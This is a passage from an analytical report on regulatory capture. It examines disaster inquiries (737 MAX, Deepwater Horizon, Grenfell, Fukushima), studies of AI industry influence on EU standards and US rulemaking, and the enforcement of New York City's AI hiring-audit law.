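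The FAA kept control over approving the designs of the two remaining MAX versions. OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (20 October 2026) reported that the agency had cleared the larger one, the MAX 10, after extensive safety reviews and thousands of hours of test flights.

### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 oil and gas burst from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. The explosion killed 11 workers, sank the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and caused the largest offshore oil spill in American history. President Obama appointed a national commission to investigate. According to Rusch's summary for lawyers, the Oil Spill Commission's *Final Report* (2011) traced the immediate causes to mistakes by BP, which was drilling the well; Halliburton, which cemented it; and Transocean, which owned the rig.

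The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Department of the Interior, regulated offshore safety. Many of its rules incorporated practices written by the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main trade association. The institute also lobbied against stricter regulation, and the commission concluded that this double role had weakened the institute's practices, moving them toward what nearly every operator could already meet.

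MMS had no rules on some important questions. Before leaving a newly drilled well, a crew can check the cement with a negative-pressure test, in which they reduce the pressure inside the well and watch whether oil or gas flows in. At Macondo the crew misread the results, which was a major contributor to the blowout. Landowner Law's blog post *Here's the section from the National Commission report on the MMS failure* (2011) reproduces the commission's finding that MMS did not require the test or prescribe how to do it. MMS also had no detailed requirements for testing the cement.

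The standard was therefore weakened before any inspection. Where no rule applied, the companies decided what was safe without agency review. The problem was mostly that the agency's rules fell short of its duty to ensure safe drilling, which is not strictly an enforcement gap. Management-based regulation of AI can fail in the same way if an authority never decides what a developer's plan must contain.

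MMS also had conflicting duties. The Reagan administration created it in 1982 to expand offshore drilling (Grossman, 2011), and the agency both regulated safety and collected the government's income from leases and royalties. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* quotes the commission's view that the agency had a built-in incentive to promote drilling "from birth". Its officials also lacked the technical knowledge to challenge the companies. KUNC (2011) reported the complaint that regulators had been "consistently outmatched" and the commission's advice to pay enough to attract good technical staff.

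The Interior Department abolished MMS and gave its duties to separate bodies. One now collects the revenue, another manages the leases, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement inspects the rigs. KUNC reported that the commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, called the initial separation of revenue from regulation "a move to the good" but wanted safety officials to have greater independence. The department also made safety management plans compulsory in October 2010. It based the rule largely on a practice from the American Petroleum Institute, so it still relied on the industry's text after the disaster.

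### Was the offshore regulator captured?

Christopher Carrigan, whom Moss and Carpenter cite, argues that the Minerals Management Service (MMS) favoured production because elected politicians wanted it, not because companies had captured the agency. Presidents and legislators of both parties had asked for more domestic oil and more royalties, and many voters agreed. Three weeks before the Deepwater Horizon blowout, President Obama announced plans to open new areas to offshore drilling.

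Carrigan's account implies that the agency's leniency should appear in decisions that follow political priorities, such as its budget, how quickly it grants permits and its reluctance to write new rules. If companies had instead won over individual officials, the leniency should appear in how inspectors behaved.

The Interior Department's inspector general reported in May 2010 that inspectors at a Minerals Management Service (MMS) office in Louisiana had accepted meals, sports tickets and hunting trips from companies they inspected. One had inspected a company's platforms four times while negotiating for a job there, and reported no violations. This resembles the bargain that the rent-seeking hypothesis predicts, although it doesn't prove that he overlooked anything. Most of the conduct took place before 2007, when the agency dismissed a senior official for accepting gifts.

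The inspectors also had too much to do. A review board the department set up after the spill counted about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 facilities in the Gulf, or one for every 54. The legislature set the agency's budget, which fits Carrigan's account.

The gifts and the shortage of inspectors explain little about Macondo. Inspectors visited the Deepwater Horizon in early April 2010 and found no violations. They checked equipment against a list, but the disastrous decisions were about cement and how to interpret a test that no rule required. An honest inspector with plenty of time would very likely have passed the rig too.

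Carrigan therefore seems right that corrupt inspectors were not the main problem. But political support for drilling does not rule out industry influence, because companies can lobby the politicians who instruct the agency. The commission did not blame MMS alone, as the passage in Landowner Law shows. It argued that industry, members of Congress and several administrations had resisted or failed to support tighter safety rules and more money for the regulator. Companies objected when MMS proposed compulsory safety plans, and the agency still had not required them when the well blew out. This delay is better evidence of corrosive capture than the sports tickets are, although it is hard to tell how much of it resulted from lobbying and how much from politicians who would have favoured drilling anyway.

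### Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire spread to the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, and killed 72 people. A refurbishment completed the year before had covered the building with combustible insulation behind aluminium panels with a highly flammable plastic core. The official inquiry published its final report, the Phase 2 report, in September 2024.

English building regulations required a building's outer walls to "adequately resist the spread of fire". Government guidance described ways to meet this requirement, including a large-scale fire test of the complete wall. The local council's building inspectors had to decide whether the refurbishment complied. In practice, designers, contractors and inspectors relied on certificates and test reports that others had produced.

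The inquiry found that manufacturers had been systematically dishonest. Celotex, which made most of the insulation, put fire-resistant boards in the wall it submitted for a large-scale test, then left them out when it described the test in its marketing. The test took place at the Building Research Establishment (BRE), a former government laboratory privatised in 1997, and the inquiry concluded that BRE staff had been complicit. Arconic, which made the panels, withheld poor fire-test results from the British Board of Agrément (BBA), the private body that certified them.

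The BBA earned its income from the companies whose products it certified. According to BMTA (2024), an association of testing laboratories, the inquiry criticised the board's "inappropriate desire to please its customers". The inquiry treated the certifiers as victims of dishonest manufacturers, but thought they could have prevented much of the deception by rigorously checking the manufacturers' claims. BMTA also notes that accreditation, an outside check on a certification body's competence, was voluntary. Its members compete with some of the criticised organisations and would benefit from compulsory accreditation, but the conflict of interest BMTA describes matches the inquiry's findings.

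The word "adequately" meant little once inspectors accepted a certificate as proof of adequacy. The council relied on the designers, the designers on the certificates, and the certifiers on the manufacturers. A manufacturer's false claim gained credibility at each step, although nobody had examined it again. Gujarat's auditors had produced false reports under a similar payment arrangement.

Government officials had received warnings too. Tests in 2001 had shown how violently panels of this kind could burn, but the housing department did not act on the results or clarify the guidance. The inquiry attributed the department's later inaction largely to its ministers' deregulatory programme, which fits Carrigan's account of a political mandate better than it fits capture. Manufacturers wanted lenient treatment and benefited from the government's inaction, but that does not show that they caused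 it.

In 2018 the government banned combustible materials in the outer walls of new high-rise homes, but the inquiry wanted to go further. The Construction Index's *Grenfell report exposes BRE post-privatisation failings* (2024) describes the inquiry's proposals for a single construction regulator and a chief construction adviser, and interprets them as a call for state certification to replace private certification. In February 2025 the government agreed to create the single regulator but refused to let it test and certify products. It argued that the regulator would have a conflict of interest if it had to judge its own certificates. That concern is reasonable, since MMS also had conflicting duties, but the decision leaves certification to private bodies paid by the manufacturers whose products they certify.

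### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake off Japan's coast cut outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. A tsunami of about 14 metres then flooded most of its emergency generators, and three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament, the Diet, set up an independent commission under the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa, which interviewed more than 1,100 people and reported in July 2012.

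The plant belonged to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, which supervised it, was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. In 2006 the government issued stricter earthquake guidelines, and the agency told operators to check existing plants against them. TEPCO postponed its final report until 2016. The agency knew that the reactors needed reinforcement but left TEPCO to do the work on its own initiative. When the earthquake struck, TEPCO had completed none of the required reinforcement at the three reactors that melted down.

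At Fukushima Daiichi, the earthquake standard was up to date, and both the regulator and the operator knew that the plant fell short of it, yet the regulator repeatedly accepted delays. The commission could not rule out that the earthquake had damaged the plant before the tsunami arrived, whereas other investigators blamed the tsunami almost entirely. If those investigators are right, the missing earthquake reinforcement may not have caused the meltdowns, but the delays are still evidence of weak enforcement.

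Regulators and the company had also known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut all electrical power. In 2008 TEPCO calculated that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible. It commissioned further study instead of building defences, and gave the agency this estimate only four days before the disaster.

The commission called the relationship between regulators and operators a typical example of "regulatory capture". It said power companies had lobbied through their federation to soften or postpone new requirements, and regulators had depended on the companies for expertise. This case meets more of Carpenter's test than the others because there was a written standard to compare against, a clear shift away from it, and evidence that the industry had sought the shift.

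The regulators themselves also feared that stricter rules would imply that existing plants were unsafe, which might lead to lawsuits and shutdowns. National policy favoured nuclear power, and the agency was inside the ministry responsible for that policy, so it would have found it hard to close a plant even if no company had objected. In his introduction to the English version, Kurokawa blamed Japanese habits of obedience and reluctance to question authority. Critics replied that blaming a national culture excuses the individuals who made the decisions.

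In September 2012 Japan replaced the agency with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which is independent of the ministry. The new authority can require existing reactors to meet new standards before they operate, so an operator that postpones the work now bears the cost of a closed plant.

### The steps that recur

In all four cases, companies influenced how strictly the standard would apply to them before anyone checked compliance. Boeing's description of MCAS affected how much scrutiny the system received, oil companies helped write the practices that MMS adopted, cladding manufacturers supplied the evidence for what counted as adequate, and TEPCO set its own date for compliance. An AI developer has a similar influence when it decides whether a model has reached a threshold in the developer's own safety framework.

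In three of the cases, people knew about the danger, but the information did not reach anyone both able and willing to act. At Boeing, employees who were supposed to represent the FAA did not pass it on. In the cladding case, manufacturers and a test laboratory did not pass on what they knew, and the government did not use old test results it already had. TEPCO did not pass on its estimate of the tsunami for years. More of the usual inspections would not have revealed much of this. A duty to disclose bad test results directly to the regulator would have been more useful, if officials had been willing to act on them.

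Sanctions played little part before any of the disasters, so the investigations are poor evidence about whether larger fines would have helped. They are better evidence about how agencies are structured. Separating safety regulation from industry promotion is a common response, which governments adopted after Fukushima and Deepwater Horizon. But Congress had already removed the promotion of aviation from the FAA's safety mission in 1996, two decades before the agency certified the 737 MAX. Separation removes one conflict of interest but does not give a regulator its own engineers, and the FAA, which had too few, still depended on Boeing.

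### What disaster investigations cannot establish

Investigators study regulators after a disaster, and the features they find may be just as common at regulators that have not had one. Suppose that 160 of 200 agencies that supervise dangerous industries delegate much of the checking to companies, that this makes no difference to safety, and that 5% of agencies have a disaster. Eight of the ten disasters will then occur at agencies that delegate. Investigators will find delegation in 80% of the cases and may well blame it, although 80% of the agencies without a disaster (152 of 190) delegate too.

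Hindsight also distorts the evidence. An investigator who knows that a sensor failed will notice the engineer who asked about it, even in 600,000 pages of records. The managers saw that question among many others. Suppose engineers object to 100 designs out of 1,000, managers overrule every objection, and two of the 100 designs later fail. Both failures will have followed an ignored warning, but the other 98 warnings will have been about designs that did not fail. This does not excuse the managers. If only three of the other 900 designs fail, the designs that drew objections are six times as likely to fail (2% against 0.33%), so the objections deserve attention. But calculating this requires a count of all the objections, which an inquiry into a single disaster does not make.

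Investigators also have a political audience, and words such as "capture" attract attention. The four reports did not use a common definition of the term. Their documentary findings, such as the dates of meetings and the contents of test records, are therefore more reliable than their general judgments about regulators.

Comparisons with places that escaped disaster can correct some of these errors. The Onagawa nuclear plant was closer to the centre of the 2011 earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi and had the same regulator, but its owner had built it on higher ground and it shut down safely. Weak regulation alone was therefore not enough to cause a meltdown, and the company's choices also mattered. European aviation authorities had also accepted the MAX, relying largely on the FAA's work. They had less reason than the FAA to favour Boeing, so their mistake was probably to trust the FAA's checks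 too much.

The oil spill commission found that between 2004 and 2009, offshore workers in American waters died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked, although many of the same companies operated in both places. This suggests that regulation mattered, but the comparison covers ordinary workplace deaths, which may have different causes from a blowout.

After the Grenfell Tower fire, the British government tested panels from other towers and found similar cladding on more than 400 high-rise buildings in England. Most of these buildings had never had a serious fire, and an investigation of Grenfell alone would not have identified them.

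## Interviews and document studies of AI industry influence

Researchers who study the influence of AI companies usually cannot demand emails and testimony, as disaster investigators can. They interview people who work close to policymaking, analyse news reports, and count who sits on committees and who files comments. These methods can find attempts at influence, but they rarely show whether an attempt changed a rule or how an authority applied it. Carpenter's test requires evidence of both the attempt and the change.

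### What policy experts reported

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. They found interviewees through their employers, published lists of AI policy specialists, web searches and personal referrals, and sought a range of backgrounds and ideological leanings. Two interviews were with congressional staffers, one current and one former, five with academics and other researchers, six with American civil society organisations, and four with policy organisations in the EU and the UK. The team did not contact anyone then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose AI, so the interviewees could describe what companies did in public or in meetings but not what the companies had planned.

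Each interviewee saw a table of ways in which industry can influence policy and said which ones mattered most for AI. They most often named these:

- Agenda-setting (15 interviews) is influence over which problems and remedies policymakers discuss. Companies told officials, for example, that the United States must avoid regulation to win an AI race with China.
- Advocacy (13) includes lobbying, private meetings and social events.
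- Academic capture (10) is influence over researchers through funding, computing power or jobs.
- Information management (9) means withholding facts or publicising only the favourable ones. One interviewee pointed out how little OpenAI had disclosed about its GPT-4 model compared with earlier ones.

These figures count the interviews in which someone thought a channel important. They do not measure how often companies use it or whether it works. The sample was small and not random, and the table may have prompted some answers, so the difference between 13 and 10 means little.

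Most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured American policy on general-purpose AI, although many worried about its influence. They mostly feared weak rules or none at all, whereas Stigler described industries that seek regulation to limit competition. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and one thought that regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model already costs a billion dollars.

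The interviewees talked much less about enforcement than about the content of rules. Wei and colleagues think this is probably because no authority in the United States, the UK or the EU was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. Grantmakers at a philanthropic foundation cited Facebook, which had enabled advertisers to target housing advertisements by race, as a warning. In their account, regulators had let technology companies break old rules, sometimes for ten years, because the regulators lacked the expertise to understand what was happening, not because they were captured, and each year without enforcement made the next seem more normal.

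Some interviewees expected the revolving door to speed up once agencies began applying AI rules, because a company's survival could depend on how an agency interprets one line of law. One also worried that AI auditors attend the same events as the companies they assess, which could lead to cultural capture.

Agenda-setting may affect enforcement more directly. Interviewees noted that by publishing voluntary commitments, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, companies offer lawmakers a ready-made form of regulation. Under a statute such as California's SB 53, the authority can end up enforcing the text of such commitments. Wei and colleagues add that this self-regulation can be beneficial and that companies may adopt it sincerely.

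### Counting capture in news reports

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, tried to measure industry influence on a larger scale. Seven experts met weekly for ten months and listed 27 mechanisms in five categories. The categories are direct influence on policy, such as lobbying; conflicts of interest, such as the revolving door; market influence; "elusion of law", which includes ignoring or misreading existing laws; and influence over public debate and knowledge.

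Two researchers then independently searched each of 100 news articles for these mechanisms. They took 25 articles at random from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters reports from three periods around four events: the AI summits in the UK, South Korea and France, and the final negotiations on the EU AI Act.

The team found 249 instances, and only 11 articles contained none. Influence over public debate was the most frequent category, followed by elusion of law. The most common argument against regulation, that it stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles.

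The results depend heavily on how the researchers chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the private forum's articles but only 3% of the Reuters reports (about 10 of 25 and 2 of 75). The forum articles came from researchers interested in capture, who had naturally collected articles about it. The Reuters sample is fairer, but journalists report what is new and visible, so lawsuits probably get far more coverage than private requests to regulators.

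Many of the 249 instances would not count as capture under Carpenter's test, or even as influence on a regulator. A company's breach of a privacy law, for example, is evidence of capture only if the authority overlooks it because of industry pressure. The list also includes exaggerating what a technology can do, and governments "adopting industry framing", which may only mean that ministers agree with companies. Any one of these was enough to keep an article out of the "no capture" group.

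The two readers also often disagreed at first, choosing exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and none in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion and dropped labels they could not agree on. In one case, a reader classed a partnership between the French developer Mistral and a German defence company as economic coercion of the German government. Discussion can correct such errors, but another team might have settled on different labels.

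Birhane and colleagues write that they do not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it, but they conclude that their findings show its breadth and depth, and they want policymakers to treat it as an emergency. The count supports only the narrower conclusion that reports about AI policy often describe companies resisting or reinterpreting rules. The list may be more useful than the totals, because an investigator can use it to decide which meetings, payments and job moves to check in a particular case.

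### How drafting settles later enforcement

In Europe, much of the dispute over what the AI Act requires takes place before any authority opens a case. Under the Act, for example, the remaining risk from a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, must be "acceptable". The Act leaves the details to harmonised standards, which are European technical standards. A company that follows them is legally presumed to meet the requirements they cover. For most high-risk systems, the company carries out its own conformity assessment, the procedure for declaring that a product meets the requirements.

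Suppose a harmonised standard required companies to document how they had looked for bias in recruitment software but set no limit on the bias itself. A company whose software wrongly rejected twice as many women as men could still meet the standard. An inspector could check its documents, but to act against the biased results, an authority would have to overcome the presumption that the company had complied with the law. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for years, warned that a company can "tick all the boxes" while the harm remains.

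The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private bodies whose members are national standards organisations, to write the standards. Their joint committee on AI is JTC 21. In *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 people who appeared to belong to the committee. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society.

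The group found most of these people on LinkedIn because CEN and CENELEC do not publish a membership list. It saw no reason to expect bias in this method, but consultants and company staff may advertise such work more than civil servants do. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) puts the membership at more than 200. If there were exactly 200 members, including all 143 on the group's list, companies and consultancies could have held between 39% and 68% of the places, depending on who the other 57 were.

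The Commission acknowledged at the time that industry was in the majority and called this a "functional feature" of technical standards. It later gave a different account to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints against EU institutions. *EU's AI standards process faces probe* (Law Society of Ireland, September 2025) reported that she had opened an inquiry after a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory. In its reply to her, the Commission cited a questionnaire that the committee's own inclusiveness group had launched in March 2025, and said that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

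The newer figure may be right, since the EU had paid for more civil society experts to take part. But the results are on a platform open only to registered users, and the Commission did not say how many members had replied. "Independents" may include self-employed consultants. The Commission has no official statistics on whom the members represent.

Membership figures are a rough guide to power. National delegations vote on the drafts, and a multinational can join the delegations of several countries where it has offices. One anonymous expert described a meeting in which people from seven countries made the same point and all turned out to have the same line manager. An official on one national committee said that at most five people there actually write the standards. The four organisations that EU law recognises as representing small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment receive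 EU funding but cannot vote. However, the small-business organisation chairs the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, so companies of different sizes do not always have the same influence or interests.

### A dispute over an international standard

The committee's disagreement over ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, is better evidence of influence than a list of its members. An expert who worked on both the international and the European standards told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American technology companies had pushed to use ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act's quality management requirements. A Microsoft employee had edited the international standard and was also editing the European one.

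The Commission explained that ISO uses "risk" to mean risk to the organisation, while the AI Act uses it to mean risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. According to the same expert, the ISO definition would have let companies balance profit against human rights. The committee decided to review the ISO standard line by line and depart from it where necessary. The Commission judged the standard unsuitable for the purpose.

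Industry therefore appears to have tried to weaken the standard and largely failed, at least on this point, but the dispute delayed work on quality management by more than a year. Some of the people Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed suspected that large companies wanted such delays, and one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees had similar suspicions about standards bodies. Neither group of researchers offers proof, and a company may sincerely prefer one international standard because it sells the same product everywhere. Whatever the motive, slow standards leave companies and authorities without an agreed test, and the EU has since postponed the rules on high-risk systems.

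The Commission can resist a weak draft in several ways. Seven of its officials were registered as observers on the committee, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. They used a checklist to assess whether each standard left room for arbitrary choices and whether others could reproduce its tests, and they found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements. The Commission can also refuse to publish a reference to a finished standard, in which case following that standard brings no presumption of compliance. The European Parliament and member states can object even after publication. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that anyone in a participating country can also comment on a draft during the public enquiry.

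Even if capture occurred, outsiders would still struggle to prove it. They would need to see who proposed a wording, who objected and what changed, but the committee's minutes and working papers are confidential. Its code of conduct forbids participants to reveal other participants' identities or employers without consent. The Commission denied that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing the affiliations and papers. It argued that drafts have no legal effect and that disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

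### The code of practice for general-purpose AI

The EU used a different procedure for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, chaired the drafting of a code of practice that explains how developers can meet their duties under the Act. Signing the code is voluntary, but the code is likely to influence what the authorities accept as sufficient to meet those duties.

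Corporate Europe Observatory objected in January 2025, during the drafting, that developers had better access than everyone else. They could discuss the text with the chairs in dedicated workshops without the other participants. Nearly 1,000 organisations and individuals had expressed interest in the process, and the Commission had received 430 submissions. The Commission's published answers to the group deal with the standards committee and do not mention these workshops. Two of the chairs, Bengio and Nuria Oliver, defended the first draft, arguing that it would make mostly non-European developers follow some basic rules and reduce risks that they were uniquely placed to address.

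Access of this kind proves an opportunity to influence the text, but not that the text changed. Birhane and colleagues cite a published complaint that each stage of drafting weakened the code until protections for human rights became optional. Carpenter's test is designed to detect this kind of change. To attribute it to developers, however, an investigator would have to show that they had asked for it and that the chairs had not made it for another reason, such as doubts about what the Act allowed them to require.

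The code is also demanding in some areas. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that industry's part in writing standards and codes could dilute the limits on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision. But they also find that the code requires extensive measures against misuse and cyberattacks, which receive relatively little attention in the Act itself. Developers may have resisted some duties more than others, or they may already have been doing much of what the code requires on security. Counting weakened and strengthened clauses would not show which explanation is right without evidence of what developers did before the code.

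### Why drafters need companies

A standard that nobody can apply is easy to evade. If it requires a test that no laboratory can reproduce, a company can dispute every result and the authority will probably lose in court. Developers know how their systems fail, what a test costs and how long it takes, and regulators often have no other source for this information. The Commission also argues that companies should help make harmonised standards workable because they are the main users.

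One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought that companies may pay for technical staff in government because badly designed regulation is bad for business. Another, a former congressional staffer, said that technical expertise makes the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. This could be because experts correct mistakes or because they make legislators timid. The staffer also said that companies like to argue about technical details, which they know far more about than anyone else involved.

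Sebastian Hallensleben, the chair of JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that many participants prefer standards based on best practice to enforceable requirements. Their technical knowledge does not entitle them to that outcome, because knowing how a system works is different from deciding how much harm the public should accept. An engineer can explain that halving a model's error rate would take six months, but whether the lower error rate is worth the wait is a political question, and the engineer's employer has money at stake in the answer.

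### Evidence in public comments

If companies mainly contribute expertise, their comments to regulators should contain it. American agencies usually publish a proposed rule or a request for information, invite comments and post them online. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied the evidence in comments about AI. From 13,698 comments, they removed short submissions, mass mailings and files they could not process, and analysed the remaining 2,664. The comments concerned 40 proposals or requests from ten federal agencies. Each proposal or request had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report.

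One study used language models to find and help classify the sources that each comment cited, and checked samples by hand. Among comments of equal length, those from universities, civil society, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which mostly cited websites.

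The researchers looked for information capture, in which companies gain control over decisions by supplying more technical material than others can match. They found little evidence that public comments alone work this way. This fits the earlier interviews, in which only one of the 17 experts mentioned information overload as a channel of influence.

Citations are an imperfect measure of expertise, however. A developer that describes its own test results may cite nothing and still give the agency information that no university has. The study also does not measure whether agencies followed the comments. Tran and colleagues cite earlier work by the political scientist Susan Yackee and others, who found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have more influence on final rules. They also cite a study of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to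 comments came without any change to the binding text. An agency may discuss a comment at length mainly to protect its rule in court.

Companies can also exert influence through lobbying, testimony to Congress and the press. A company can file a comment with little detail and present its data in a private meeting, where competitors and academics cannot challenge it. An agency could prevent this by relying only on technical claims whose supporting data it can publish or have an independent expert check.

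## Compliance checks on AI rules and company commitments

Comment files and committee lists show who tried to influence a rule. Researchers have also checked whether companies followed adopted rules and kept their commitments. Their results depend heavily on how they treat companies that publish nothing, because outsiders can seldom see what those companies do internally.

### New York City's hiring law

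New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that employers use to screen job applicants or decide promotions. The city enacted it in late 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it in July 2023, after two delays. It was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), a study of how employers responded.

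An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must hire an independent auditor every year, publish the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. For each sex and each racial or ethnic group, the auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool passes 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination.

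Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.4 complies if it publishes the figure, although other discrimination laws still apply. Legislators relied on publicity to make applicants avoid biased tools and employers buy fairer ones.

The law sets a penalty of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuous violation. It does not specify whether violations are counted per tool, per applicant or per job advertisement, so nobody can calculate the total penalty for ignoring it.

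The department's rules limit the law to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions. A tool qualifies if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgment. Two employers could therefore run the same software on the same applicants and only one would need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process. The law provides no formal way to challenge that description.

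### Why an employer's silence is not a breach

Wright and colleagues began with 568 employers, mostly ones that had recently hired Cornell University graduates. They removed those with no likely connection to New York, leaving 511, and drew a random sample of 391. In October and November 2023, 155 trained students searched the employers' websites and job listings as an applicant might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both.

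These figures do not give a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many of the 391 employers used a tool that the law covers. If 20 did, 18 audits would mean that 90% had published one. If 200 did, the share would be 9%. Wright and colleagues call this state of public knowledge "null compliance", and they list seven possible reasons why a search might find nothing:

- The employer uses no such tool.
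- It uses one but has never heard of the law.
- It has decided that the law does not cover its tool.
- It accepts that the law applies but is still looking for an auditor.
- It has an audit and has decided that publishing it is too risky.
- It notifies candidates by email or post, which the law permits.
- It has published the documents where the students did not find them.

Some of these are breaches and others are not, and the employers' answers did little to settle which. Only 26 replied to follow-up emails, and 23 of them said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs to comply. Two sent audit reports, which a motivated applicant could easily have missed too.

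The published audits look suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. Yet in a companion study, people who worked for audit firms said in interviews that many tools on the market, possibly most, fall short of that rule. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, although Wright and colleagues could not establish why. By September 2024, a crowd-sourced list contained 25 companies that had posted reports, two of which had since removed them, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*.

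An employer with a bad audit result has a good reason not to publish it, since it could help a federal regulator or a rejected applicant bring a discrimination case that costs far more than the city's fine. In Gujarat, auditors sent their reports to the regulator, so a plant that wanted to hide its pollution needed the auditor to falsify the readings. A New York employer can commission an honest audit and not publish it, so making auditors more honest would solve only part of the problem.

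The rule is weakened mainly at the interpretation step, where employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. The department wrote the definition after two rounds of public comment. Under Carpenter's test, this would be capture only if employers had pressed the department to narrow the definition against the law's purpose. As Wright and colleagues point out, companies commonly judge for themselves whether a rule covers them, so the arrangement alone is not evidence of capture.

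Illinois's human rights law, by contrast, has prohibited employers since January 2026 from using AI in employment decisions if it has a discriminatory effect, as National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) explains. An employer there has less to gain from arguing over how much weight a score carries, but someone still has to discover the discrimination.

### The State Comptroller's audit

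In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. His office is not part of the city government, so it had no obvious stake in the department's reputation or the employers' interests. Its staff interviewed officials, read files, tested the complaint system and repeated some of the department's checks.

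The compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the department relied mainly on complaints and received two in those two years. The auditors found a possible reason when they made 12 test calls to 311, the city's public hotline, and only three reached the right place. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. Applicants are also unlikely to complain if they don't know that software rejected them.

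The department had separately reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential breaches, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and whether the results were properly public. The department had a formal enforcement workbook and an agreement with the city's technology office for expert help, but its staff used neither in making these decisions, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

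The 17 breaches are only potential ones because no employer has had the chance to contest them, and the Comptroller's staff may have read the law too strictly. But even if half were unfounded, the department would have found only about one in eight of the rest. The department had taken the 32 companies from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union because they had published audits, so the problems arose among employers that had visibly tried to comply. Neither review examined the employers that had published nothing, which may have committed the worst breaches.

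The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that its resources were limited. Its claim about non-compliance has little value, because the evidence came from a hotline that misdirected most test calls and a review that missed most of the potential breaches. The department fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another, promising better complaint handling, regular checks that audits are up to date, and more use of the technology office. It would not study why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding breaches without complaints, or fully investigate the 17 potential breaches, although these measures were the most likely to show how many employers were breaking the law.

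Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, whereas Timko and Schmidt report the Comptroller's view that the law allows proactive enforcement. Both may be right if the department can check public websites on its own initiative but has no power under this law to demand an employer's internal records. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, a consultancy that sells bias audits, and DLA Piper is a law firm that advises employers, so both firms benefit when employers expect stricter enforcement. Their factual accounts of the Comptroller's audit agree.

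### Was it a lack of money?

The department's budget partly supports its excuse. Mayor Zohran Mamdani's preliminary budget for the 2027 fiscal year cut the department's funding from $81.7 million to $74.7 million, although he had campaigned to double it. According to Streetsblog NYC's *Mamdani's Regulatory War on Delivery Apps Under Threat Amid Budget Crunch* (2026), a deputy commissioner told the city council in March 2026 that a complaint took six months to become an investigation. The council had meanwhile given the department several new laws to enforce.

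By November the situation had changed. *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), a briefing for companies by the law firm WilmerHale, describes plans to add 71 posts to a staff of 450 and to create a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. In September the department announced a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash over its treatment of workers. The department has also issued a policy statement warning companies about harmful uses of algorithms, and WilmerHale cites Local Law 144 as one of the rules the department enforces in this area.

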